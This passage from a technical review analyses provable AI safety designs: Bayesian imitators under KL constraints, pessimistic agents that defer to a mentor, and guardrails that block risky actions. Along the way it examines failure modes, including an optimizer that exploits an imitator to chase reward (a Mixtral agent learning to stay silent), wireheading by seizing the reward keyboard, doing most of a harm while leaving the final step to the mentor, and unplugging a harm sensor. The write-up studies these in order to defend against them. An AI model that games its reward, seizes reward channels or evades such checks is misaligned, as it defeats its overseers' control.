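is the query bound from before and *W*(*z*) is the number that gives *z* when multiplied by its own exponential. The limit goes to zero as *p* does, so events that are unlikely enough under the mentor stay unlikely. It gets there very slowly, though, partly because the theorem has to allow for an event that happens only on runs with an unusually large number of queries. Rearranging the formula, we find that it falls below 1 only if *p* is less than e<sup>−*Q*</sup>. If *Q* were only 10, the mentor's probability would have to be below 1 in 22,000 for the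 theorem to offer any protection, and below 7 × 10<sup>−23</sup> for it to keep the agent's probability under 1%.

For harm that a single action causes, the step-by-step inequality gives a far tighter limit. If the mentor's chance of a catastrophic action is at most *p* in every situation the agent might get into, the agent's chance per step is at most 2*p*, and its chance over the whole run is at most 2*pT* + α/*w*. This limit doesn't cover harm that builds up from a pattern of individually reasonable actions, and the assumption about *p* must hold even in situations the mentor would never have got into.

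### Three fussy clients

The paper tests the imitator on a simulated travel agency where the mentor looks after three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the mentor decides four things: whether it should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. She works by intuition and varies her choices, saying yes with probability one third, two thirds or 1 for each client and feature, giving 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 possible models of her. The 17 actions are the 16 combinations of four answers, plus doing nothing. At each step at most one client asks, the first with probability 1/4 and the other two with probability 1/16 each. A client leaves the agency once the recommendations fit some other set of preferences a hundred times better than her own.

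With α = 10<sup>−14</sup>, the imitator queried the mentor about 487 times per run, averaged over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client ever left. It handled about 96% of the roughly 12,300 client requests per run alone. It was very cautious at first. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading model gave a probability of 2/9 to one recommendation for the second client. A rival model with about a four-millionth of the leading model's weight gave the same recommendation 1/9, and the imitator used 1/9.

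The theorems look very different when we put in the same numbers, with equal prior weights for all the models:

| Quantity | Proven limit | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the true model ever leaves the set | 1 in 190 million | |
| Sum of cubed query probabilities | 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> | cannot exceed 32,768 |
| Expected queries in the run | 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | about 487 observed |
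| Chance of an event that the mentor never causes | 1 in 190 million | |
| Chance of an event that the mentor causes once in a billion runs | none below 1 | |

The limit in the last row would fall below 1 only if the mentor's probability were smaller than e to the power −6 × 10<sup>19</sup>, a decimal point followed by about 27 billion billion zeros, which in practice means zero. The imitator has a strong guarantee against doing things the mentor never does, such as sending a client who insists on a Michelin star to a restaurant without one. But a client can also leave because a long series of acceptable recommendations had the wrong proportions. The mentor herself has a small chance of losing a client that way, so the theorem doesn't protect against it.

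The gap between 487 and 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> comes from the proof as well as from the choice of α. Raising α to a hundredth of *w* would reduce the limit on the sum of cubes from 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>31</sup>, which is still too large to be useful. The actual number of queries can be estimated from how quickly the agent drops a rival model. The rival's weight must fall to about 10<sup>−14</sup>, which takes 46.5 halvings. When the mentor's probability for a feature is two thirds and the rival's is one third, each answer doubles or halves the odds, and a query achieves a third of a halving on average. That is about 140 queries per client, or 420 for all three, plus some more for the features that take longest to settle. So in this example the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/α, while the proven limit grows in proportion to 1/α. Cohen and colleagues say that their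 route to the bound was roundabout and that they don't know whether a better one exists.

Like Cohen and Hutter, they suggest an initial block of queries to raise *w*. The effect depends on the model class. A single query nearly doubles the true model's weight if half the models confidently predict one action and half another, but the weight hardly changes if each query contradicts only one model. Even if the true model's weight were already close to 1, with 17 actions and α = 0.01, the bound would still allow the sum of cubes to be as high as 600 million. Classes rich enough for the real world make *w* far smaller than in this example.

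### Why an optimizer can exploit an ordinary imitator

An imitator does roughly as well as its mentor. Developers who want more than that often train an optimizer to seek reward and penalize it for moving too far from an imitator, which they call the base policy. They commonly fine-tune language models this way, using the original text predictor as the base. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*. For an optimizer with policy π and a base policy β, it is

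KL(π‖β) = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/β(*a*)),

summed over all possible sequences of actions *a* and measured in nats. Making a sequence certain when the base policy gives it a probability of 1 in *N* costs ln *N* nats. With 10 nats the optimizer can make certain something that the base policy does once in 22,000 runs, and with 20 nats, once in 485 million.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this fails when the base policy is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages its models of the mentor. Suppose the mentor never presses a certain button, but the imitator hasn't seen enough to be sure and gives pressing it a probability of 1%. Training minimizes KL(mentor‖imitator), which is only 0.01 nats here. An optimizer that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the mentor. An optimizer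 that presses the button every time has a divergence of ln 100 = 4.6 nats from the imitator. Training penalizes an imitator much more for giving too little probability to what the mentor does than for giving some probability to what the mentor would never do.

The paper's main theorem covers imitators that consider every computable model and favour short programs. For any model of the mentor and any event that has never happened, such as the first power cut in a building, there is a second program that behaves exactly like the first until the event happens and then pursues maximum reward. If this change takes *k* extra bits to write, the second program has at least 2<sup>−*k*</sup> of the first one's prior weight. The two programs make the same predictions until the event, so no earlier data can separate them. When the event happens, at least about 2<sup>−*k*</sup> of the imitator's weight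 is therefore on reward-seeking, and the optimizer can switch to it with about *k* bits of divergence, or 0.69*k* nats. An optimizer with a simple reward function only needs to wait for a simple event that has never happened before. With *k* = 29, a budget of just over 20 nats lets it seek reward for the rest of its life.

More training data hardly helps, because *k* doesn't depend on how long the imitator watched the mentor. Data can only make the simple events no longer unprecedented. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of time. It compares this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

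A different measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. If the designer limits total variation distance to 1%, the optimizer can put 1% of its probability on a disaster that the mentor would never cause, even if the base policy copies the mentor perfectly.

### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral 8x7B. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward was the sentiment of each student reply, which a second model scored from 0 to 1. Mixtral also served as the base policy. The usual penalty per word fragment was hard to tune, so the researchers built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL limit of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

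The agents learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tends to produce an empty line from the student, which counts as neutral and scores 0.5. When allowed to diverge 20 nats from the imitative model, the agent used much of that allowance at the start to begin the silence. Continuing it took few nats, because an empty line is a likely continuation of a conversation made of empty lines. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it did not have enough to change the spacing, and it stayed silent only part of the time. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people in the data while staying within 10 nats of the model trained to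 imitate them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the untrained base model's transcript above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of pairs and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%. The silences were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the budget per token was smaller. A developer who monitors only the average divergence per token would therefore miss the change.

The experiment supports part of the theory, because Mixtral gave noticeable probability to simple behaviour that people rarely show, and the optimizer found and amplified it. But Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator over all programs, and nothing unprecedented triggered the switch. Silence is also simple in itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple in general. A silent teacher is a minor harm, and one small setup with a few training runs can't show how often larger systems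 behave like this.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

The proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator as the base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model assigns, instead of the average. As long as the true model is credible, these probabilities are never higher than the mentor's own, so the optimizer is at least as far from the cautious imitator as it is from the mentor. Any budget the designer sets for the distance from the cautious imitator therefore also limits the distance from the mentor. In the button example, one credible model gives pressing the button a probability of zero, so the cautious imitator does too, and no finite budget allows the optimizer to press it.

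The optimizer must be able to decline to act, because when the credible models disagree about everything, every policy is infinitely far from the base and the optimizer can only ask the mentor. This will happen often in new situations. With α = 10<sup>−14</sup>, a variant of a dominant true model stays in the credible set if it takes up to about 46 extra bits to describe, so a simple event that has never happened before can trigger a query even after years of good predictions.

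The protection is again strongest for things the mentor never does. Suppose the mentor causes some accident with probability one in a billion. If the accident brings more reward, a budget of 10 nats lets the optimizer raise that probability to about 52%, and a budget of 1 nat lets it reach about 6%. Human mentors make mistakes, so the budget has to be small compared with the negative logarithm of the probability of their worst mistakes.

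Cohen and colleagues could not test the cautious imitator as a remedy, because nobody knows how to compute it for a large model. They think an ensemble of models might be a step towards it, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the plausible hypotheses.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what its mentor couldn't. The authors partly concede this, claiming only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". With 10 nats, an optimizer can always perform as the mentor does on her best day in 22,000, but it can't use a method that she would never try. Another commenter replied that if designers can extend a reward function to new situations, they can probably extend a notion of normal behaviour too. The first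 answer to this was that reward functions can be extended further, since a person can sensibly reward an agent for curing malaria without recognizing the intermediate steps as things she might have done herself. That is a good reason to want agents that plan for reward, but planning for reward also removes the comparison with the mentor that made unusual steps detectable. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead work on the agent's beliefs about reward. Their agent allows for a large negative reward that the true environment never gives, so after a long run of high rewards it becomes wary of novel schemes.

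## Planning for reward against the worst credible world model

An agent that plans for reward needs world models to predict the results of actions its mentor may never have taken, and it needs data to make those models accurate. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent leaves exploration to its mentor and applies the worst-case rule to whole plans.

### Why the agent should not explore by itself

In their paper on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues show why an agent guaranteed to approach the best available behaviour can never stop exploring. Their argument uses an imaginary world that matches the real one up to a chosen moment.

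Suppose an agent has pulled a red lever nine times, with poor results, and will never pull it again. Suppose also that there is a second world that behaves like the real one until the tenth pull, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart from what it has seen. If it is in the second world, it misses the maximum reward every time it leaves the lever alone, so it doesn't approach the best behaviour there. An agent that has to succeed in both worlds must therefore pull the lever a tenth time, and by the same argument an eleventh, and so on forever.

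The argument applies to any computable sequence of actions, including dangerous ones. If a sequence has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000. According to the paper, three well-known designs with this kind of guarantee (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq) all try everything in this way. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

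An agent that simply maximizes expected reward can stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one button always gives a reward of 1/2. A second button gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on, and the agent starts with a probability of one half that the step never comes. Its discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one step later counts 90% as much. At the start, trying the second button has an expected value of 0.59, against 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the button will never give a reward. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent never tries the button again, even if it starts giving rewards at step 5,000. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep trying.

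They also designed an agent, Mentee, that asks a mentor to explore for it. Mentee estimates how much it would learn from watching the mentor for stretches of various lengths, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to ask. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it asks goes to zero. They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells containing reward dispensers and traps that give a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and the three exploring agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

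When Mentee isn't asking the mentor, however, it follows the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over its world models. Cohen and colleagues warn that following this plan can still destroy Mentee if the models generalize badly to something new. The pessimistic agent instead ranks plans by their minimum expected reward across its credible world models.

### Choosing a plan and deciding whether to ask

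Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The *value* of a plan in a world model is the average reward the model predicts for it, with later rewards counting less, so it also lies between 0 and 1. A number β, below 1, sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It takes world models in order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds β. These form the credible set.
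2. For every plan, it finds the lowest value that any model in the set gives. This is the plan's pessimistic value.
3. It picks the plan with the highest pessimistic value, *Y*.
4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight. It then works out *X*, the value of acting as that mentor would in that world.
5. It draws a random positive number *Z*, for example one between 0 and 2.
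6. If *X* is greater than *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* is zero, it queries the mentor. Otherwise it takes the next action in its own plan.
7. It updates the world models on the result, and the mentor models too if the mentor chose the action.

Take the valve from the heating plant again, with the same three world models and some invented values for the two plans:

| Plan | Radiator model (weight 0.90) | Old-pipe model (0.08) | Boiler model (0.02) | Pessimistic value, β = 0.95 | Pessimistic value, β = 0.99 |
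|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Keep it shut | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With β = 0.95, the agent plans to open the valve. With β = 0.99, the set includes the boiler model, so the agent plans to keep the valve shut. Suppose it thinks the mentor is equally likely to open the valve or leave it. If it draws the radiator model and a mentor who opens the valve, *X* is 0.80, which is 0.20 more than *Y*. The agent asks if *Z* is smaller than this difference, which happens 10% of the time. With the old-pipe model and the same mentor, it asks 5% of the time. It doesn't ask if it draws the boiler model or a mentor who leaves the valve alone. Overall, it asks about 4.7% of the time and otherwise leaves the valve shut.

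This agent looks for a plan that is acceptable in all of its world models, and it asks the mentor when the mentor might do better than that plan. Its models can therefore disagree about a danger without the agent asking, so a designer who wants the agent to report every credible danger to a human needs a different rule.

The random number *Z* must sometimes be close to zero, so that even a small possible advantage for the mentor eventually leads to a query. It must also sometimes be greater than 1, so that the agent sometimes acts alone however promising the mentor looks. The operators must always give a reward above some small positive minimum. A pessimistic value of zero then means that, for every plan, at least one credible model predicts something worse than the agent has ever met.

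Nobody could run this procedure on a realistic problem. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix looks far enough ahead to estimate values to a chosen accuracy. For an accuracy of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, it must look 44 steps ahead, which produces 5 × 10<sup>39</sup> possible futures even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards. The pseudocode also recalculates the minimum at each step, so the worst model can change partway through a plan. This can make the agent more pessimistic than the definition requires, but never less.

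### What holds in the long run

Cohen and Hutter give two long-run guarantees: the agent comes to do at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of asking the mentor for help goes to zero. Both hold with probability 1 if the agent's hypotheses include the true world model and the true model of the mentor.

The proof of the first result uses the fact that, under Bayesian learning, every model eventually either loses all its weight or comes to agree with the truth about the consequences of what the agent actually does. In the long run, the credible set contains only models that agree, so the pessimistic value of the agent's usual behaviour is close to the true value. Suppose the mentor could still do better by some fixed margin, again and again. The true models keep some weight forever, so the agent would keep drawing them, seeing the mentor's advantage, and deferring to the mentor.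 After enough observations of the mentor's actions and their results, all the credible models would accurately predict where the mentor's policy leads. That policy would then have a higher pessimistic value than the agent's own plan, which is impossible because the agent always picks the plan with the highest pessimistic value.

The performance guarantee compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current position, so it can still hold after the agent falls into a trap. Protection against irreversible harm therefore requires a separate theorem.

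The theorem about queries also doesn't establish that Cohen and Hutter's agent queries its mentor only finitely many times. As with the imitator, the agent could still query infinitely many times even though its query probability goes to zero. Rohin Shah, who was summarizing the agent for his *Alignment Newsletter*, made the stronger claim that the number of queries is finite in a comment on the forum post that announced it.

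### A twin world that ends in zero reward

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. An *event* is any set of histories, each ending in an action, and it happens when the agent's history becomes one of them. It could be a boiler explosion or, in Cohen's example, "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The theorem gives a probability that the agent never takes the action that makes a given event happen for the first time. In that case, if the event ever happens, the mentor chose the action that first made it happen.

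The proof uses the same device as the lever argument, with the reward reversed:

1. Take the true world model and construct a twin that makes identical predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever.
2. Until the event happens, no observation can favour the truth over the twin. The twin's weight therefore stays at a constant fraction *c* of the truth's weight, however long the agent lives.
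3. While the twin is in the credible set, any plan that causes the event with its next action has a pessimistic value of zero. If some other plan has a positive value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent asks.
4. The models outside the set weigh less than 1 − β altogether, so the twin must be inside whenever its own weight is more than 1 − β. That holds as long as the truth's weight stays above (1 − β)/*c*.
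5. The truth's weight starts at *w*. By the fair-game argument that kept the imitator's true model credible, the chance that it ever falls to (1 − β)/*c* is at most (1 − β)/(*cw*).

The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is therefore at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*).

Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. If the true model takes 20 bits, *w* is about 2<sup>−20</sup>, and if the twin takes ten more bits, *c* is 2<sup>−10</sup>. For a failure chance of 1%, 1 − β has to be 0.01 × 2<sup>−30</sup>, or about 9 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, so the agent must guard against models to which it gives a probability of about one in a hundred billion.

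| Prior weight of the truth, *w* | Relative weight of the twin, *c* | 1 − β needed for a 1% failure chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2<sup>−10</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 2<sup>−20</sup> | 2<sup>−10</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| 2<sup>−20</sup> | 2<sup>−30</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>−18</sup> |
| 2<sup>−1000</sup> | 2<sup>−30</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>−313</sup> |

Twenty bits is far too few to describe a real building, and the last row is nearer to what a rich hypothesis class would require. The initial period of mentoring that Cohen and Hutter suggest can raise *w*, which takes a designer from the second row of the table to something like the first. It doesn't improve *c*, because the event is as complex as before, and if it doesn't happen while the mentor is in charge, the twin and the truth keep the same relative weights.

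The bound can fail only if the true world model's weight falls, and that fall is the same whichever event is at stake. One value of β therefore covers all events with a relative weight of at least *c* at once, and the 1% doesn't grow with the number of events.

The designer also doesn't have to define the event, as long as the class contains its twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory, which covers every event that a computer can recognize within slightly stricter limits. For example, a class of all world models that run in polynomial time covers all events that a program can recognize in polynomial time. A designer who can say roughly how hard a disaster would be to recognize can therefore protect against it without knowing what it is. However, this makes the class enormous, so *w* is small.

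It follows that, while the twin is credible, a plan has no pessimistic value at the moment it would cause the event, so the event is useless to the agent as a means to reward. For instance, if nobody has ever disconnected the agent's off switch, the agent would see no advantage in being the first to do so.

### What counts as a precedent

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If a heating agent could halve its building's gas use, doing so would be unprecedented, and the twin of that event predicts zero reward, just as the twin of an explosion does. If β is high enough to cover both, the agent won't cause either event until the mentor has done so first.

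Some new events are unavoidable and easy to describe, such as the agent's millionth step. When that step arrives, a twin that predicts zero reward from then on gives every plan a worst-case value of zero, so the agent asks its mentor what to do. If the reward is still positive after the step, the twin's prediction was false and it loses all its weight. With the β from the worked example, and with nearly all the weight on the true model, such a twin stays credible until then if it takes at most 36 extra bits to describe, so each milestone that simple can lead to a query.

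The protection against an event also ends once the event has happened. Suppose the mentor floods the basement once and the operators keep giving positive rewards. That refutes the twin that predicted zero reward after a flood. A second flood is a new event with its own twin, which takes a few more bits to describe, and a third flood has another. A large enough β covers those twins as well, but then it also covers the second and third occurrences of everything useful. Almost any action is unprecedented under some description, so what the agent treats as new depends on which descriptions are short in its programming language.

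The condition about who chooses the last action leaves a more serious gap. Suppose the agent can do something profitable that starts a smouldering fire, and the fire destroys the building 40 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than 40 steps away make up only 1.5% of a plan's value. The twin that predicts zero reward after the fire therefore hardly lowers the plan's value, and the agent may go ahead. When the fire is about to take hold and no action can prevent it, every plan has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent asks for help. The building burns down whatever the mentor does, but the theorem still holds because the mentor chose the action at that step.

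Cohen responds in the forum post that taking an action that will eventually cause the fire, with at least some given probability, is also an event, and it happens as soon as the agent acts. The theorem covers this event if the class contains its twin. But to recognize the event, a program has to predict the fire as well as notice it, so the event may fall outside the class even when the fire is inside, and its twin will usually need a higher β.

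Another corollary is that as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero, provided that a program within the limits can identify those actions. So if the mentor is careful enough never to do the thing that starts the fire, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to do it either.

### The mentor who flips a coin

The agent need not become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter give a counterexample with two actions, heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin and so earns 3/4 on average. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, with probability 1.

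An observer could detect this. Suppose she is initially unsure whether the actions come from a fair coin or from one with a slight bias towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, she would have only a small chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the bias, but with the agent in charge she is certain to become that sure eventually.

The observer's becoming 99% sure is an unprecedented event that a program can easily recognize, so the safety theorem applies to it. The event is certain to happen, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly won't take the action that causes it, so the mentor almost certainly will. The agent's choices bring the observer close to 99%, and then one of the mentor's own fair flips comes up heads and convinces her. This result is harmless and even welcome, since heads gives more reward. But if a harm builds up gradually, like the wrong mix of restaurants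 that drove clients away from the travel agency, the agent could do nearly all the damage, leave the last step to the mentor, and still satisfy the theorem.

### Who is giving the reward?

Cohen and Hutter also give an argument about *wireheading*, where an agent takes control of the source of its reward instead of doing what the reward is for. They present it as informal motivation and say that their theorems don't depend on it.

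Suppose operators watch the agent and type its reward on a keyboard. One world model predicts that the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another predicts that it depends on which keys are pressed. The models agree as long as satisfied operators press the keys, so normal experience can't show which is right. If the keyboard model is right, the best plan is to seize the keyboard and stop anyone from taking it back. An agent that averages its models might seize it just to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its credible set would value this plan at the satisfaction model's low estimate, because it would expect the operators to be unhappy about the seizure.

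This works only if the satisfaction model is in the set. Human satisfaction may be much harder to describe than the state of a keyboard. If describing it takes 20 more bits, and the keyboard model has nearly all the weight, β must be within about a millionth of 1 for the set to include the satisfaction model. Cohen thinks this kind of good behaviour requires a much lower β than the safety theorem requires for an event like the death of everyone. The paper recommends taking the worrying half of the argument more seriously than the reassuring half.

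### Safe settings and useful settings

An imitator also approaches its mentor's performance, so the case for a pessimistic planner depends on it outperforming the mentor. Cohen and Hutter have only an informal argument that it will, except in simple examples like the coin. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what those people have seen. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit such patterns.

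But β = 0.99 is not a safe setting in any of the cases worked out above. With *w* = 2<sup>−20</sup> and *c* = 2<sup>−10</sup>, the formula gives an upper bound of about 10 million on the chance of failure, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the chance of failure to 1%, the agent could rely only on patterns with less than about a one in a hundred billion chance of being a coincidence. After a long enough period of mentoring, that threshold might rise to one in 200,000. People must miss some patterns that certain, but surely far fewer than at β = 0.99.

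In the post announcing Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen concedes that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. It would need more observations before it started to act, and it might never become much better than a human. Shah took this to mean that the agent might always defer to its mentor. For any fixed β, the theorem about queries rules that out in the limit. But there is no finite-time bound, so the agent could still defer for as long as anyone would want to run it.

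Shah compared pessimism to impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing the world too much. He doubted that a method with no knowledge of human values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. But he thought the idea was valuable, because AI systems may be able to avoid the worst outcomes just by not doing drastic things in unfamiliar situations. He gave the example of an agent that sees lava for the first time and is unsure whether it is good or bad. The agent's expected reward for stepping on the lava may be zero, the same as for ordinary ground, so it will walk around the lava only if it also dislikes risk. Cohen (2023) is more confident in his Oxford thesis than in the post, and presents pessimism about carefully measured uncertainty as a viable way to build safe artificial agents.

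Cohen suggests making the agent practical by replacing the minimum over models with an adversary, which would search for a simple world model that fits the past well but makes the agent's plan look bad. *Safety cases for Pessimism* adds a requirement that this model's loss on the agent's data, possibly including a penalty for complexity, not be much higher than the best model's. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the data, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of its prior weight, the β from the worked example allows a total gap of about 25 nats over the agent's whole experience. Over a million observations, that is 0.000025 nats each. If a designer instead sets the tolerance at 0.001 nats per observation, the total is 1,000 nats, and the agent has to guard against a vast number of models that the data have already ruled out.

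## Vetting single actions by the highest credible estimate of harm

Cohen and Hutter's agent can steer around a danger that only some of its world models predict without ever asking a human about it. Bengio and colleagues apply the worst-case rule to single actions instead of whole plans. Their *guardrail* is a check at run time that blocks a proposed action when its estimated risk is too high. A separate system proposes the actions, and for each one the guardrail does the following:

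1. It finds the credible set of world models, using the same α rule as the cautious imitator.
2. It takes the highest probability of harm that any model in the set gives for the action.
3. If that probability is above a limit *C*, it blocks the action. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

At a limit of 2%, the guardrail would block the valve action at the heating plant with α = 0.01, which keeps the boiler model in the set, but not with α = 0.05.

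The paper's guardrail only rejects actions. In the experiment, the agent must choose among the actions that remain, and the run ends if none do. A designer can instead have the agent ask the mentor at the first block, so that a human hears of every credible danger, or only after the guardrail has blocked every alternative, which takes less of the mentor's time. Either way, the guarantee covers only the actions that the guardrail lets through, and nothing checks the mentor's choices. The paper doesn't limit the number of blocks, so it doesn't limit the number of queries either.

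### Bounds for independent and dependent data

If the data are independent samples from one fixed source, such as records picked at random from a large archive, the guardrail doesn't need a credible set. It multiplies each world model's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that model, picks the model with the largest product, and uses that model's probability of harm as its estimate. For the valve, the products are 0.0009, 0.0008 and 0.018, so the guardrail picks the boiler model and estimates a 90% probability of harm. After one safe opening it would still pick the boiler model, but after two it would pick the radiator model and estimate 0.1%.

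Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough independent data, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. By then the true model has more weight than any other, so another model can have a larger product of weight and harm probability only if it gives a higher probability of harm. However, nobody can tell when there is enough data, and the theorem gives no protection before then. It also assumes independent data, and an agent's own experience isn't independent.

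The second bound allows for dependent data. Let *w* be the true model's prior weight and δ the chance of failure that the designer will accept. If α is less than δ*w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm that any credible model gives,

at every step and for every action that anyone could propose. The acting system can therefore search through a million candidates for one that gets past the guardrail without weakening the bound.

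The proof uses the same fair-game argument that showed the imitator's true model stays credible. Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by the true model's posterior weight is never expected to rise. The chance that it ever rises twentyfold is therefore at most 5%, so any α below *w*/20 keeps the true model in the set with a probability of at least 95%.

With 1,024 equally likely models and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 4.9 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Even when one model has nearly all the weight, the guardrail must take into account any other model up to about 20,000 times less likely.

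In general, no tighter limit on the fall in the true model's weight is possible. Suppose the true model starts with a small weight and assigns a 5% probability to a particular first observation, a rival assigns it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. In the 5% of cases where the observation happens, the true model's weight falls to about a twentieth of its prior value, and no later evidence restores it.

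The paper also has a weaker bound that doesn't need a credible set. It takes the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, then divides by δ*w*. In the example, dividing by δ*w* multiplies the product by 20,480. A model with half the posterior weight and a 0.1% probability of harm would push the bound to about 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The paper gives an example of what can happen without realizability. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses give heads a probability of 60% and 40%. The posterior swings infinitely often between near certainty in one hypothesis and in the other. If an action is safe under one and dangerous under the other, the guardrail keeps alternating between allowing and blocking it, however much data comes in.

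### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a *bandit*, a repeated choice among slot-machine arms. Each of the ten arms has a known list of ten zeros and ones. A hidden list of the same kind, the reward vector, determines the rewards and has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible values. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a 1, and each payout adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a payout exceeds a threshold, set near the average reward expected from the best arm, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. High rewards are therefore dangerous, as when profit conflicts with safety. The agent favours arms with higher expected rewards and plays for up to 25 steps.

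The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting:

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true reward vector | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Weighted average of all vectors | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than the guardrail that knows the truth |
| Highest credible estimate, small α | Blocks nearly everything, so few deaths and little reward |
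| Highest credible estimate, middling α | Similar to the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Highest credible estimate, α near 1 | Rarely blocks, so frequent deaths |
| Rule for independent data | About as cautious as the small α |

Even when the agent knew the risk exactly, a limit of 10% per step did not keep it alive, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 steps dies in 93% of episodes. Keeping the chance of death below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per step. A designer who relies on the credible set also has to allow for δ.

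A rough calculation shows why a small α blocks so much. Suppose a wrong vector is off by 1 on one arm's average reward. Each pull of that arm typically cuts the vector's weight, relative to the true vector's, by a factor of about 1.6. This relative weight takes about 20 pulls to fall by a factor of 20,000, and the episode has only 25 steps. The agent also can't pull an arm that the guardrail has blocked, so it can't collect the evidence that would most quickly unblock that arm.

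The worst-case rule is meant to protect the agent when a correct minority of models has too little weight. The experiment never tested that situation, so the comparison with averaging is less discouraging than it looks. The program picked the hidden vector at random from all 1,024, and the agent's prior gave each vector equal weight, so the prior was exactly right. With an exact prior, about 5% of the actions that the average rates at 5% do explode, and the worst-case rule can't improve on that accuracy.

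The researchers also measured how often the estimate was at least as high as the true risk when the agent chose arms at random and nothing blocked or killed it. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees, though the guaranteed frequency is below zero once α is above 1/1,024. The overall frequency is also misleading because safer arms raised it. For arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually gave too low an estimate.

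### What counts as harm, and who records it

Harm is a yes-or-no variable in this theory, and the bounds hold for any definition of it. People or sensors might record harm directly, and then each record updates the weights. The designer might instead write a rule that gives each resulting state a probability of being harmful, or use a language model to judge the states, perhaps unreliably. Bengio and colleagues leave building such a source of harm judgments to future work.

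The hypotheses can also disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose that opening a drain has a 30% chance of flooding an empty basement, and the operators have never said whether this is harm. If one credible hypothesis counts it and another doesn't, the guardrail's estimate is 30%. The definition's time limit matters too. If harm means a fire within the next minute, the guardrail will pass an action that starts a smouldering one, but extending the limit to a year requires every hypothesis to predict what the agent and everyone else will do in that time.

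A harder problem arises when harm is an event under one hypothesis and somebody or something's record of that event under another. As with the satisfaction and keyboard models of reward, no data can separate the two hypotheses while the records are accurate. If the agent unplugs the basement's water sensor and the next flood goes unrecorded, that flood counts as harm only under the first hypothesis.

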